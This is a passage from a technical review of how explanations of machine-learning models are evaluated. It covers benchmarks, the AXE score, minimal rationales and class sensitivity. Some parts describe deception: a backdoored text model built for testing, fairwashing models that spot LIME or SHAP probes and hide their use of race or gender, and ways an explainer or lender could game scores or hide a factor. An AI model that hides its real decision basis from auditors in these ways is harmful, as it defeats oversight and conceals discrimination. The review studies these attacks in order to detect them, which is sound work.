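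Researchers tested nine attribution methods on three image datasets. Plain gradients and their variants did best on small photographs, while integrated gradients and related methods did best on road signs and were the most stable across datasets. Both groups generally beat class activation maps, which are coarse heatmaps computed from a network's later layers.

This ranking depended on the settings. Gradient methods did better when the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. Integrated gradients and its relatives did better when explaining raw class scores, while class activation maps did better when explaining probabilities. Yang and colleagues used the same benchmark to find favourable settings for each group, then applied them in the main comparison. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which they considered unreliable and slow.

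The planted answer is also inexact, because the researchers know that the trigger causes the prediction but not which of its pixels the network needs. If half of the trigger is enough, a minimal rationale covering only that half would be correct but have a recall of 50%.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks build known answers into a wider range of models, so the scores from 2021 and 2024 are best treated as historical results. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network does one simple thing, such as adding weighted features or computing a logical AND. The idea comes from software unit tests, which check one function at a time.

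On networks that only add up weighted features, nearly all explainers made no errors. On an AND of ten features, the mean squared error was 0.000 for integrated gradients, 0.010 for Shapley value sampling, 0.064 for LIME and 0.355 for KernelSHAP. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between them must come mostly from how well they estimate those values, rather than from a flaw in Shapley values themselves.

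The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One test network has features that add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test because it applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. When Lee and colleagues followed the recommendation in the original DeepLIFT paper, the error fell to 0. This was a fault under any view of what an attribution should be, because the program did not match DeepLIFT's own definition.

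For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that obeyed most reliably, removing one word at a time placed all of the attribution on the trigger word. Shapley value sampling placed 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. They suggest that integrated gradients fails because its straight path needs inputs halfway between two words, which don't exist.

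The most explicit definition of a right answer comes from Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. They work with artificial pictures of birds made from separate parts, such as wings and a beak. The true importance of part j is

gj = f(x) − f(x without part j).

The framework calls for training on pictures with parts missing, so that removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar input. The paper tests nine explainers on images, tables and time series and reports significant limitations. But its formula for the correct explanation is the same as the formula for occlusion, so it would make (1, 0, 0) the right answer for the approval rule and mark the Shapley values as wrong.

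For tabular data, they lower each feature by one hundredth of its range instead of removing it, which changes how important the feature is taken to be. Their rule returns 1 when 0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2) is above 0.6. At (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.875. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the sum to 0.375 and reverses the decision, but setting x1 to 0.99 lowers it by less than 0.0001. So x1 is decisive when importance is measured by removal, but has almost no importance when it is measured by the small decrease.

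*AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a new explainer and a benchmark with a known attribution for every case. The new explainer assigned the least attribution to pure noise features on every synthetic dataset. The paper also proposes using such benchmarks to select and tune explainers automatically. Users would then adopt the benchmark's definition of a right answer, perhaps without noticing.

### Two right answers for one film review

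Each of these benchmarks assumes that a decision has one correct explanation. This assumption can fail even when we know the model completely, as it did for the approval rule, which had four correct answers.

Camburu made this argument in 2020 with an imaginary model that scores film reviews. It gives 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it gives 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9.

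| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient rationale |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.117 | yes |

The three words can be added in six orders. "Nice" adds 0.7 in the two orders where it comes first and in the one where only "very" precedes it. It adds 0.1 when only "good" precedes it, and nothing when it comes last, because "very good" already gives 0.9. Its average is (3 × 0.7 + 0.1)/6, or about 0.367, which is roughly three times the value of "very". But the model didn't use "nice" for this review, because it stopped at "very good".

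Camburu calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation because they average over altered versions of the review, and calls the rationale a pointwise explanation because it covers only what the model used on the review as written. Both explanations are true of the model. A benchmark that used {"very", "good"} as the correct answer would penalise a Shapley explainer for ranking "nice" above "very", and one that used the Shapley values would penalise a rationale for leaving "nice" out.

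One could try to settle the matter by asking people. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three players who scored 5, 4 and 0 and were paid, as a group, the highest of their scores. Participants divided the 5 units as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, whereas a minimal sufficient rationale would name only the first player. Camburu objects that the study doesn't report how many people took part or what instructions they received. A story about sharing money may also make people think about fairness, which the Shapley value was designed for.

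Camburu also criticises studies that compared Shapley explainers with L2X, an explainer that selects rationales, on synthetic data with a known answer. Both kinds of explainer happened to have the same correct answer on those datasets, but the studies did not mention this. She recommends that anyone who introduces an explainer or a test specify what it is intended to find. Shanklin and colleagues recommend something similar for faithfulness measures.

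A benchmark with a declared target can still show how accurately an explainer calculates what it is supposed to calculate, as it did with the DeepLIFT fault. It can also compare explainers that share a target, such as KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling. It can detect explainers that wrongly credit a feature the model ignores, because occlusion, single-baseline Shapley values and minimal sufficient rationales all give such a feature no credit, although conditional Shapley values can. It cannot support an overall ranking of explainers with different targets, except on cases where the targets agree.

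### Scoring explanations without a planted answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject planted answers, and they also reject tests that alter the input. They propose three principles for any score of an attribution:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
- Model relativism: when the model changes, the score should not always favour the same explanation.
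- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike those in the data.

Rawal and colleagues base their case against planted answers on linear models, where benchmarks often use the coefficients as the right answer for every input and compare only ranks or signs. An explanation that ranks x1 above x2 then gets the same score whether the coefficients are (0.7, 0.3) or (0.99, 0.01). They count this as a violation of model relativism. It seems fairer to call the comparison coarse, since the score would change if the second coefficient were larger than the first.

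Their own score, AXE, starts from the idea that a good explanation picks out the features that best predict the model's output. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a dataset and record its predictions.
2. For one input, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
3. Using only those features, find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar to this one.
4. Predict the model's output for this input from the recorded predictions for those k neighbours.
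5. Repeat for every input. AXE is the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the model's actual output.

Every step uses real data, so the model never receives an unrealistic input. Like the decoder of Dasgupta and colleagues, AXE tests whether the model's prediction can be recovered, but it uses the values of the chosen features rather than the attributions. Instead of fixing n, one can calculate AXE for each n and take the area under the resulting curve.

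Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clouds of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 when x1 is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation with x1 as the top feature scores about 1, because the neighbours along x1 all have the same output. An explanation with x2 as the top feature scores about 0.5. They compare this score with the prediction gap on important features (PGI), the average change in output when noise is added to the top-ranked features. With small amounts of noise, PGI is 0 for both explanations, because adding noise to either feature doesn't move the point across the boundary at x1 = 0.

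### Explanations that hide discrimination

The main experiment uses an attack that Slack and colleagues devised in 2019. The attacked model uses a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to decide real cases. When it detects the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it switches to a harmless feature, called a foil, and the explainer reports the foil as the reason for the model's decisions.

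Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets on credit and criminal justice. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature as the most important. A metric passed if it scored the protected attribute above every foil. AXE passed all ten tests. PGI failed three, and a companion metric (PGU), which perturbs the lowest-ranked features and expects little change, failed seven. These are the three cases where PGI preferred a false explanation:

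| Model | PGI, true explanation | PGI, false | AXE, true explanation | AXE, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, built to fool LIME | 0.032 | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| COMPAS, built to fool SHAP | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.968 | 0.761 |
| COMPAS, built to fool SHAP with two foils | 0.005 | 0.039 and 0.041 | 0.956 | 0.746 and 0.731 |

PGI fails here because its perturbations can produce the artificial inputs on which the model follows the foil. This is good evidence that someone who controls a model can deceive both explainers and perturbation tests. In a wider comparison on four datasets, PGI and PGU also gave surprisingly high ranks to an explainer that returned random attributions.

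In a January 2026 sequel, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues reuse the same ten tests and apply the principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. Model relativism is more demanding here, because a good score should favour different explanations for models that reach similar predictions by different mechanisms.

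### What AXE measures

AXE cannot meet that demand when two models make identical predictions on the dataset. The only information it uses about a model is its recorded predictions, so it gives any particular explanation the same score for both models, however differently they work.

In Janzing and colleagues' example, a model uses only the first of two identical features, yet an explanation that names the second still gets a perfect score. If the features agree in only 90% of cases, the unused feature can still score 0.90. The foils in the fairwashing tests predicted the output poorly, scoring between 0.68 and 0.77. A foil that closely tracked race would have been much harder to detect.

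In Sarpong and Commey's terms, AXE measures association rather than the effect of an intervention. It measures how informative the chosen features are in the data, which matches faithfulness only when the informative features are the ones the model uses.

It can also miss features that the model uses. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each condition holds half the time, neither condition alone predicts the output. With n = 1, a correct explanation therefore scores about 0.5, the same as one that names an irrelevant feature. Setting n = 2 fixes this, but the user has to know that two features are needed.

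An explainer could also exploit the score. For example, a lender's model might look only at income and approve 70% of applicants. For each approved applicant, the explainer names an irrelevant feature such as shoe size. With enough neighbours, most of them will be approved applicants, so AXE correctly predicts approval. For each rejected applicant, the explainer names income, and AXE correctly predicts rejection. The explainer gets a perfect score while giving a false reason for 70% of the decisions.

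AXE cannot distinguish between the three attributions for the approval at (1, 1, 1). Occlusion, the Shapley value and the linear fit all rank condition 1 first, so they get the same score when n = 1. When n = 2, conditions 2 and 3 are tied for second place, and either choice leads to the right prediction. AXE does not use the sizes of attributions, so it is coarse in the same way as the rank comparisons that Rawal and colleagues criticise.

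There seems to be no published reply to AXE. The closest is a general objection by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, in their 2026 framework, that an explanation can reproduce a model's output without reflecting how the model reached it. Rawal and colleagues could answer that explanations are valued in user studies for helping people predict a model, and that AXE tests this directly. That answer is reasonable for a user who wants to predict decisions about ordinary cases. But an auditor who asks whether a model uses race, or only something correlated with it, has to change race while keeping everything else fixed. This can produce the kind of unfamiliar input that AXE avoids and that the attacked models were built to detect.

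## Minimality and what short explanations leave out

An explanation can be true of a model and still contain more than it needs. The rationale {1, 2, 3} is sufficient for the approval at (1, 1, 1), but it would remain sufficient without condition 2 or without condition 3. Minimality rules out such padding, but people use the word for three properties:

- A rationale is subset-minimal if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. "Minimal" has had this meaning so far.
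- A rationale is the smallest, or cardinally minimal, if no other sufficient rationale for the same decision has fewer features.
- An explanation is simple to read if people can take it in easily.

Dembinsky and colleagues call the last property parsimony and treat it separately from fidelity. The most common measure of parsimony is the size of the explanation, which they trace to 51 publications. Size is measured without reference to the model, so an explanation with a single wrong feature would score very well.

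Every smallest rationale is subset-minimal, because a sufficient set inside it would be smaller, but a subset-minimal rationale need not be the smallest. Suppose the approval rule denies an applicant who meets none of the conditions. The failure of condition 1 guarantees the denial by itself, and so does the joint failure of conditions 2 and 3. Both {1} and {2, 3} are subset-minimal, but only {1} is the smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the mirror image of this case, a rule that returns 1 if condition 1 holds or if conditions 2 and 3 both hold.

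The two properties also differ in what it takes to define them. In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved that an existing logical language for asking questions about models cannot define the smallest rationale, even for decision trees. That language can express that one set of feature values contains another, and their own language adds a relation that compares the number of features.

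### Searching by deletion

The usual way to find a subset-minimal rationale is deletion search, which starts with all the features and checks them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient.

One pass is enough. If dropping a feature breaks the guarantee now, dropping it later would too, because the set would then fix fewer values.

For the approval at (1, 1, 1), the search returns {1, 3} if it tries condition 2 before condition 3, and {1, 2} otherwise. For the denial at (0, 0, 0), the order also changes the length of the rationale.

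| Order tried at (0, 0, 0) | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | drop 1, keep 2, keep 3 | {2, 3} |
| 3, 2, 1 | drop 3, drop 2, keep 1 | {1} |

The order in which an explainer tries conditions can be enough to identify it. Suppose one explainer always tries the conditions in the order 1, 2, 3, another always uses 3, 2, 1, and all eight inputs are equally common. The two explainers disagree only on (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). An observer who sees only the rationales should guess the first explainer after {1, 3} or {2, 3} and the second after {1} or {1, 2}. These guesses are right 5/8 of the time, so D is 1/4, even though both explainers run the same algorithm to the same standard.

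On real data, the deletion order can make a rationale several times longer. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that score each feature separately and add up the scores. It compares two deletion orders with a new method that finds the smallest rationale. All the rationales are sufficient in a limited sense, since the other features may vary only within a set distance of their actual values.

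| Average number of features | Breast Cancer | CREDIT | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest rationale | 4.00 | 3.76 | 5.59 |
| Deletion ordered by sensitivity | 16.27 | 3.82 | 9.45 |
| Deletion in lexicographic order | 16.58 | 12.42 | 15.60 |

Sensitivity was an excellent guide on CREDIT but hardly helped on Breast Cancer, where deletion left about four times as many features as necessary.

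The new method works because the features' effects on the score add up. Suppose an applicant is 4 points above the approval threshold and has four features that could lower the score by at most 1, 1, 2 and 4 points. If the search first drops the features that could lower the score least, it can drop three of them, for a combined loss of at most 4 points, and the rationale contains one feature. If it drops the 4-point feature first, it has to keep the other three. The method therefore sorts the features by how much they could lower the score. In networks where features interact, no such fixed ranking exists in general.

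### How fast the alternatives multiply

The approval at (1, 1, 1) has two minimal sufficient rationales, but other decisions have far more. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets at least 5 of 10 conditions, and an applicant meets all 10. Any five of those conditions guarantee approval and four are not enough, so each of the 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 sets of five is a minimal sufficient rationale. Asking for the smallest doesn't narrow the choice, because they all have five conditions.

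Bassan and colleagues use majority rules of this kind in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. The number of minimal rationales grows roughly in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features. If a rule requires 11 of 21 conditions, the decision for an applicant who meets all 21 has 352,716 minimal rationales.

### The cost of finding them

Even a single deletion step can take a lot of computation in a neural network. According to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), checking whether one set of features is sufficient is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Finding a subset-minimal rationale takes one such check per feature. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that finding the smallest rationale is generally harder, because the search has to compare all the subset-minimal ones.

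Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient rationale in ReLU networks. The difficulty depends on the definition of "sufficient."

| What happens to the other features | Difficulty of finding the smallest rationale |
|---|---|
| They take their baseline values | NP-complete |
| They take any values within a set distance | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which most theorists believe is harder |
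| They take random values, and the decision must hold with a given probability | NPᴾᴾ-hard, which most theorists also believe is harder |

Even approximating the smallest rationale is hard in the worst case. With baseline values and n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a rationale within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above 0. A factor of n is trivial to guarantee, since the full set of features is at most n times as large as any nonempty rationale.

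These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out heuristics that work well in practice. Restricting the kind of model also helps. For networks that add up separate scores, the method of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues sorts the features and then needs only about log n checks of the whole network. It took 36 seconds per explanation on Breast Cancer, against 635 for lexicographic deletion, but it was slower on FICO HELOC, at 318 seconds against 146. The programs that run these checks do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For decision trees and some logical circuits, Arenas and colleagues show that finding the smallest rationale takes only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be satisfied.

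A faster option is to test a sample of inputs instead of proving that no input changes the decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tried this with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check. On CREDIT, the average time fell from 133 seconds to 5 and the average rationale shrank from 3.76 features to 2.67, but only 31% of the rationales were sufficient. On FICO HELOC, the average rationale shrank from 5.59 features to 3.04, and only 25% were sufficient. Many of these rationales were short because the samples missed inputs that would have changed the decision.

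*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* instead trains the network to output a short sufficient rationale along with each prediction. The training penalises both long rationales and rationales that don't preserve the prediction. This avoids the search, but the explanation is no longer post-hoc, so the method can't be used to explain an existing model.

### Backup reasons

The best argument for minimality is that it keeps irrelevant features out of explanations. If a model ignores a feature, a sufficient rationale stays sufficient without it, so a subset-minimal rationale never contains that feature. Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

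The other argument for short explanations is that people have less to read. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) appeals to the well-known limits on how much information people can process. *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls the preference for smaller explanations a well-established principle, but the user studies it cites compare rationales with attributions, not short rationales with long ones. Preferring an explanation with 4 features to one with 16 seems reasonable, but the case for preferring 3 to 4 is much weaker.

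However, a minimal rationale leaves out backup reasons. An applicant given the rationale {1, 2} doesn't learn that condition 3 could have replaced condition 2. This could matter a great deal in an audit. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or lives in a favoured district, and an applicant qualifies on both grounds. The rationale "has a guarantor" is sufficient, minimal and true, but it leaves out the district's role. A lender who wanted to hide that role could have the deletion search try removing the district first, so that it was dropped whenever another reason was available.

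Strictly, {1, 2} means only that these conditions are enough, and other conditions could be enough too. But people given a single reason may well take it for the only one, so this defence works only if the explanation comes with a warning or more information.

One remedy is to list every minimal rationale. This loses nothing, since every sufficient set contains at least one of them. It works well for the approval rule but fails for the rule with 252 minimal rationales. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* shortens such lists when features are linked. If the known constraints mean that two rationales apply to exactly the same cases, it treats them as equivalent and reports only one. The explainer has to choose which one, and that choice can leave another mark.

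A second remedy is to summarise the list. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025), which is about using logical rules to explain observations, not about classifiers, calls an element necessary if it belongs to every minimal explanation and relevant if it belongs to at least one. In the approval at (1, 1, 1), condition 1 is necessary and all three conditions are relevant.

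For yes-or-no features, the necessary ones are easy to find without listing any rationales. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone reverses the decision. If changing it alone makes no difference, all the other features together are sufficient, so some minimal rationale leaves it out. Occlusion's attribution of (1, 0, 0) therefore identifies the necessary conditions. But the necessary features may not be sufficient, and here condition 1 alone is not. A decision may also have no necessary features. Under the rule that requires 5 of 10 conditions, an applicant who meets all 10 has ten relevant conditions and no necessary ones.

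### Accepting a probability instead of a guarantee

Strict sufficiency can require very long rationales, because a single unlikely input is enough to break the guarantee. A common relaxation asks only that the decision hold with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random:

Pr(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where S is the rationale and z is a random input. For the rule that requires 5 of 10 conditions, suppose each unnamed condition holds half the time, independently of the others.

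| Conditions named | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval | 100% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Number of rationales of this size | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 |

With δ at 90%, three conditions are enough. The explanation is shorter, but there are still 120 possible explanations to choose from, and the probabilities depend on how the explainer assumes the other conditions vary.

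The relaxation also breaks the deletion algorithm, because naming another feature can lower the probability. Suppose δ is 70% and an applicant who meets only condition 1 is denied. If all eight inputs are equally common, knowing only that condition 2 fails makes denial 75% likely. Also knowing that condition 1 holds lowers this to 50%. A deletion search in the order 2, 3, 1 keeps condition 2 because {1, 3} gives only 50%, keeps condition 3 because {1, 2} also gives only 50%, and then drops condition 1. The result is {2, 3}, although {2} would have been enough.

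A second pass would correct this example. But *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that even a search that continues until no single feature can be removed may stop too early, because two features may be removable together but not individually. Finding a subset-minimal rationale for one decision with a probability guarantee is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the strict version takes polynomial time.

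### When an explainer sees only a sample

Some explainers avoid the cost of checking every possible input by using only the model's decisions on a dataset. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, proved that such an explainer cannot have all four of these properties:

- Feasibility: an explanation consists of feature values that the explained case actually has.
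- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: dropping any value from an explanation would make it match some case in the dataset with a different decision. This is subset-minimality relative to the dataset.
- Coherence: if two cases get different decisions, no possible input matches an explanation of each.

They also call coherence "global consistency". It differs from consistency as Dasgupta and colleagues define it, which requires cases with the same explanation to get the same prediction.

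The proof needs only three cases with two features.

| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | class 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | class 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | class 2 |

Only case A has the value 1 for feature 2, so "feature 2 is 1" is enough to explain its decision within the dataset. "Feature 1 is 0" is not enough, because it also matches case C. Irreducibility rules out naming both values, so "feature 2 is 1" is the only explanation allowed. By the same reasoning, the explanation of case B must be "feature 1 is 1". But the input (1, 1), which is missing from the dataset, matches both explanations, so it has supposedly sufficient reasons to be in two different classes.

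Amgoud and colleagues recommend giving up irreducibility, since the law may require an explanation for every case and explanations should not be wrong. The resulting explanations can be long, as they show with a dataset of 101 zoo animals, described by 16 features and sorted into seven classes. An irreducible explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal is "gives milk", and one for classifying a crow as a bird is "has feathers". These conflict for a hypothetical animal that gives milk and has feathers. One of their coherent explainers keeps only explanations that can't conflict with any other valid one, and its explanation for the antelope uses 14 of the 16 features.

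Another approach fits a decision tree that matches the classifier on all 101 animals and explains the tree. Its explanations are short and coherent: "gives milk" for the antelope and "gives no milk and has feathers" for the crow. But the tree may differ from the classifier on other animals, so these may not be sufficient reasons for the classifier's own decisions.

The conflict comes from the missing inputs. An explainer that checks every possible input can guarantee success, coherence and minimal rationales together. No input can match sufficient rationales for two different decisions, because the model would have to return both decisions for it. The theorem therefore doesn't affect the rationales for the approval rule, but it applies when a model has too many possible inputs to check.

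### Comparing sizes at the same fidelity

Explanation sizes are comparable only at a similar level of fidelity, since an explainer can always shorten its explanations by making them less reliable. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) try to hold that level fixed with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold for new ones. For each held-out image, they find the highest attribution threshold at which the pixels above it still produce the original class when all other pixels are set to a baseline. They then choose a common threshold low enough to work for about 95% of these images and apply it to new ones.

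The table gives their results on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, for a version that keeps whole patches of the image. FastSHAP uses a trained network to estimate Shapley values quickly, and GradientSHAP estimates them from gradients.

| Explainer | Average share of the image kept | Share of predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.337 | 0.965 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.384 | 0.940 |
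| Plain gradient | 0.479 | 0.946 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.499 | 0.938 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.950 | 0.955 |

FastSHAP does best here on both counts, but on a dataset of flowers Gradient × Input did better, keeping 83% of the image while FastSHAP kept 90%. The confidence level matters as much as the explainer. Lowering it from 99% to 85% on Imagenette cut FastSHAP's average from 0.452 to 0.202.

KernelSHAP's result shows how an explainer can reach the 95% target without being informative. The target is an average over images, so an explainer can meet it by keeping the whole image 95% of the time and nothing otherwise. The sizes would then have almost exactly the standard deviation that KernelSHAP's have, which is 0.219.

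The method doesn't always keep fidelity at the chosen level. On photographs of dogs and cats, the patch-based explanations from GradientSHAP preserved 90% of predictions, but a version that selects individual pixels preserved only 79%. "Sufficient" also has a weak meaning here, because the test uses a single baseline for the missing pixels rather than every possible value.

The same photographs show why the smallest explanation may not be the easiest to read. With FastSHAP, the pixel version kept 19% of the image and the patch version kept 28%. Alkhatib and Lowry found that selecting individual pixels tends to produce scattered fragments, whereas patches form coherent regions. The pixel version was also less faithful, preserving 89% of predictions compared with 94% for the patch version.

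## Uniqueness to the input, to the model and under a standard

The approval at (1, 1, 1) has two minimal sufficient rationales, so minimality does not single out one explanation. Whether a good criterion ought to do so depends on what "unique" means. An explanation can be:

- unique to the explainer, if none of the other explainers considered would have produced it
- unique to the input, if the explainer gives it to no other case
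- unique to the model, if the explainer would not have given it for any of the other models considered
- the sole valid explanation, if nothing else meets a stated standard.

An explanation can be unique to the input without being unique to the model. Occlusion gives the attribution (1, 0, 0) to only one of the eight inputs to the approval rule, but it also returns (1, 0, 0) for a different rule, "approve if condition 1 holds".

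### Explanations that no other case receives

Dasgupta and colleagues define the uniqueness of an explainer as the share of test cases whose explanation no other test case receives. They measured it for four explainers that highlight words, applied to a linear model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of them, Anchors, searches for a rule such that the model nearly always makes the same prediction when the rule holds. Consistency and sufficiency below are their two measures of faithfulness, which they estimated from samples of 1,000 reviews.

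| Words highlighted | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When an explainer highlights every word, the true values of both measures are 1, since no other review shares the explanation. For each case, the estimator finds the other cases to which the explanation applies and records the share with the same prediction. It records 0 if the explanation applies to no other case, so both estimates are 0.

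A better estimator would not solve the problem. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that return identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

Even explanations that repeat may take many cases to check. Another experiment used decision trees' own branches as explanations, which are perfectly faithful. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the faithfulness estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases.

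A practical remedy is to make explanations coarser so that more cases share them. On the Adult census dataset, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02, even though exact SHAP values are perfectly consistent. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95, keeping only the signs to 0.68, and keeping only the ranking to 0.15. But on a chess dataset, rounding left the estimate at 0, while keeping only the signs gave 0.33. These scores describe the coarsened explanations, which contain less information than the originals.

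Other researchers consider uniqueness a strength in an explainer. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, includes the share of cases, or pairs of cases, that receive different explanations. In this catalogue, a higher share counts as better, on the grounds that explanations should be specific.

The approval rule shows the problem with both extremes. The table gives the uniqueness of several explainers when each of the eight inputs occurs once.

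| Explanation | Uniqueness |
|---|---|
| Unweighted linear fit | 0 |
| Occlusion or the Shapley value | 3/8 |
| All minimal sufficient rationales | 5/8 |
| All three conditions and their values | 1 |

The linear fit's single attribution is too generic to explain any decision. Listing all three conditions only repeats the application. Minimal rationales give three applicants the same explanation, "condition 1 does not hold", and they should, because each was denied for that reason alone. A higher score is therefore not better in itself, and it matters more whether cases that share an explanation also share the reason for the decision.

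### Explanations of rival decisions

One can also keep the input fixed and change the decision being explained. An image classifier scores every class, so an explainer can produce one heatmap for "terrier" and another for "poodle" from the same photograph. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) call an explainer class-sensitive if such heatmaps differ.

Their test takes the classifier's two most likely classes for an image, makes a heatmap for each, and measures how much the top 5% of pixels in the two heatmaps overlap. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%. An explainer passes if a statistical test shows that its median overlap is below 50%, which is a lenient threshold.

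Williamson and colleagues report that many widely used methods give nearly identical explanations whichever class they explain, but their detailed results are more mixed. They tested five existing kinds of class activation map on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 10 of the 20 combinations passed. Grad-CAM, the best known of the five, passed on only one network. A combination failed if its median overlap was not demonstrably below half, so failing does not mean that the heatmaps were nearly identical.

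The result also depends on which network layer the explainer uses. On DenseNet, all five methods passed with the last convolutional layer, but only one passed with the normalisation layer after it. Fewer than 20 channels per class were active on average in the convolutional layer, while nearly all were active in the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the sparse channels carry more class-specific information.

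Their own explainer, CASE, removes evidence that the predicted class shares with its rivals. Let γ be the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the layer's activations, and let c be the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. CASE replaces γ with

γ − (γ·c / ‖c‖²) c,

which is the part of γ at right angles to c. CASE passed on all four networks, but greater class sensitivity did not always mean greater faithfulness. On VGG, an older image network, covering CASE's top pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for ScoreCAM.

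One would expect this if the classifier relies on evidence that several classes share. A dog's fur may be good evidence for both "terrier" and "poodle", and a faithful explanation of either score should then include it. CASE explains only why the classifier scored one class above the others.

A model with only two decisions gives a more extreme example. If the approval rule scores approval as f and denial as 1 − f, the Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for approval and (−2/3, −1/6, −1/6) for denial. Both explanations are correct, but they overlap completely under a test that ignores signs. Explanations of rival decisions should therefore differ when the evidence differs, and a large overlap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

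### Can a reader recover the decision?

Explanations in ordinary language can seem specific to a decision because they name it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this on endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move for each puzzle and explained its choice. Parfenova masked every explicit mention of a move in the explanations and asked other language models to work out which move each explanation supported.

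The table shows how often two decoders recovered the chosen move on 50 puzzles.

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations barely helped, and the small gains could be due to chance. The full explanations identified the move mostly by stating it. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because answers without a readable move counted as wrong. Llama gave a readable answer 51% of the time with the position alone and 88% with the full explanation.

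GPT-4.1-mini did much better on its own masked explanations of 200 puzzles, recovering 38–40% of the moves it had chosen. It recovered the puzzles' correct moves only 6–9% of the time, so the explanations matched its choices better than they matched good play. But this part of the study didn't test GPT-4.1-mini on the position alone, so the model may have recovered many of its moves by making the same choice again.

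These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Masking is still a useful control, because a full explanation that names its move is specific but gives no reason, like highlighting every word of a review. Parfenova acknowledges that masking can remove legitimate reasons along with the giveaways.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes testing this by replacing a network's weights with random values and explaining the same image again. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't reflect anything the network learned.

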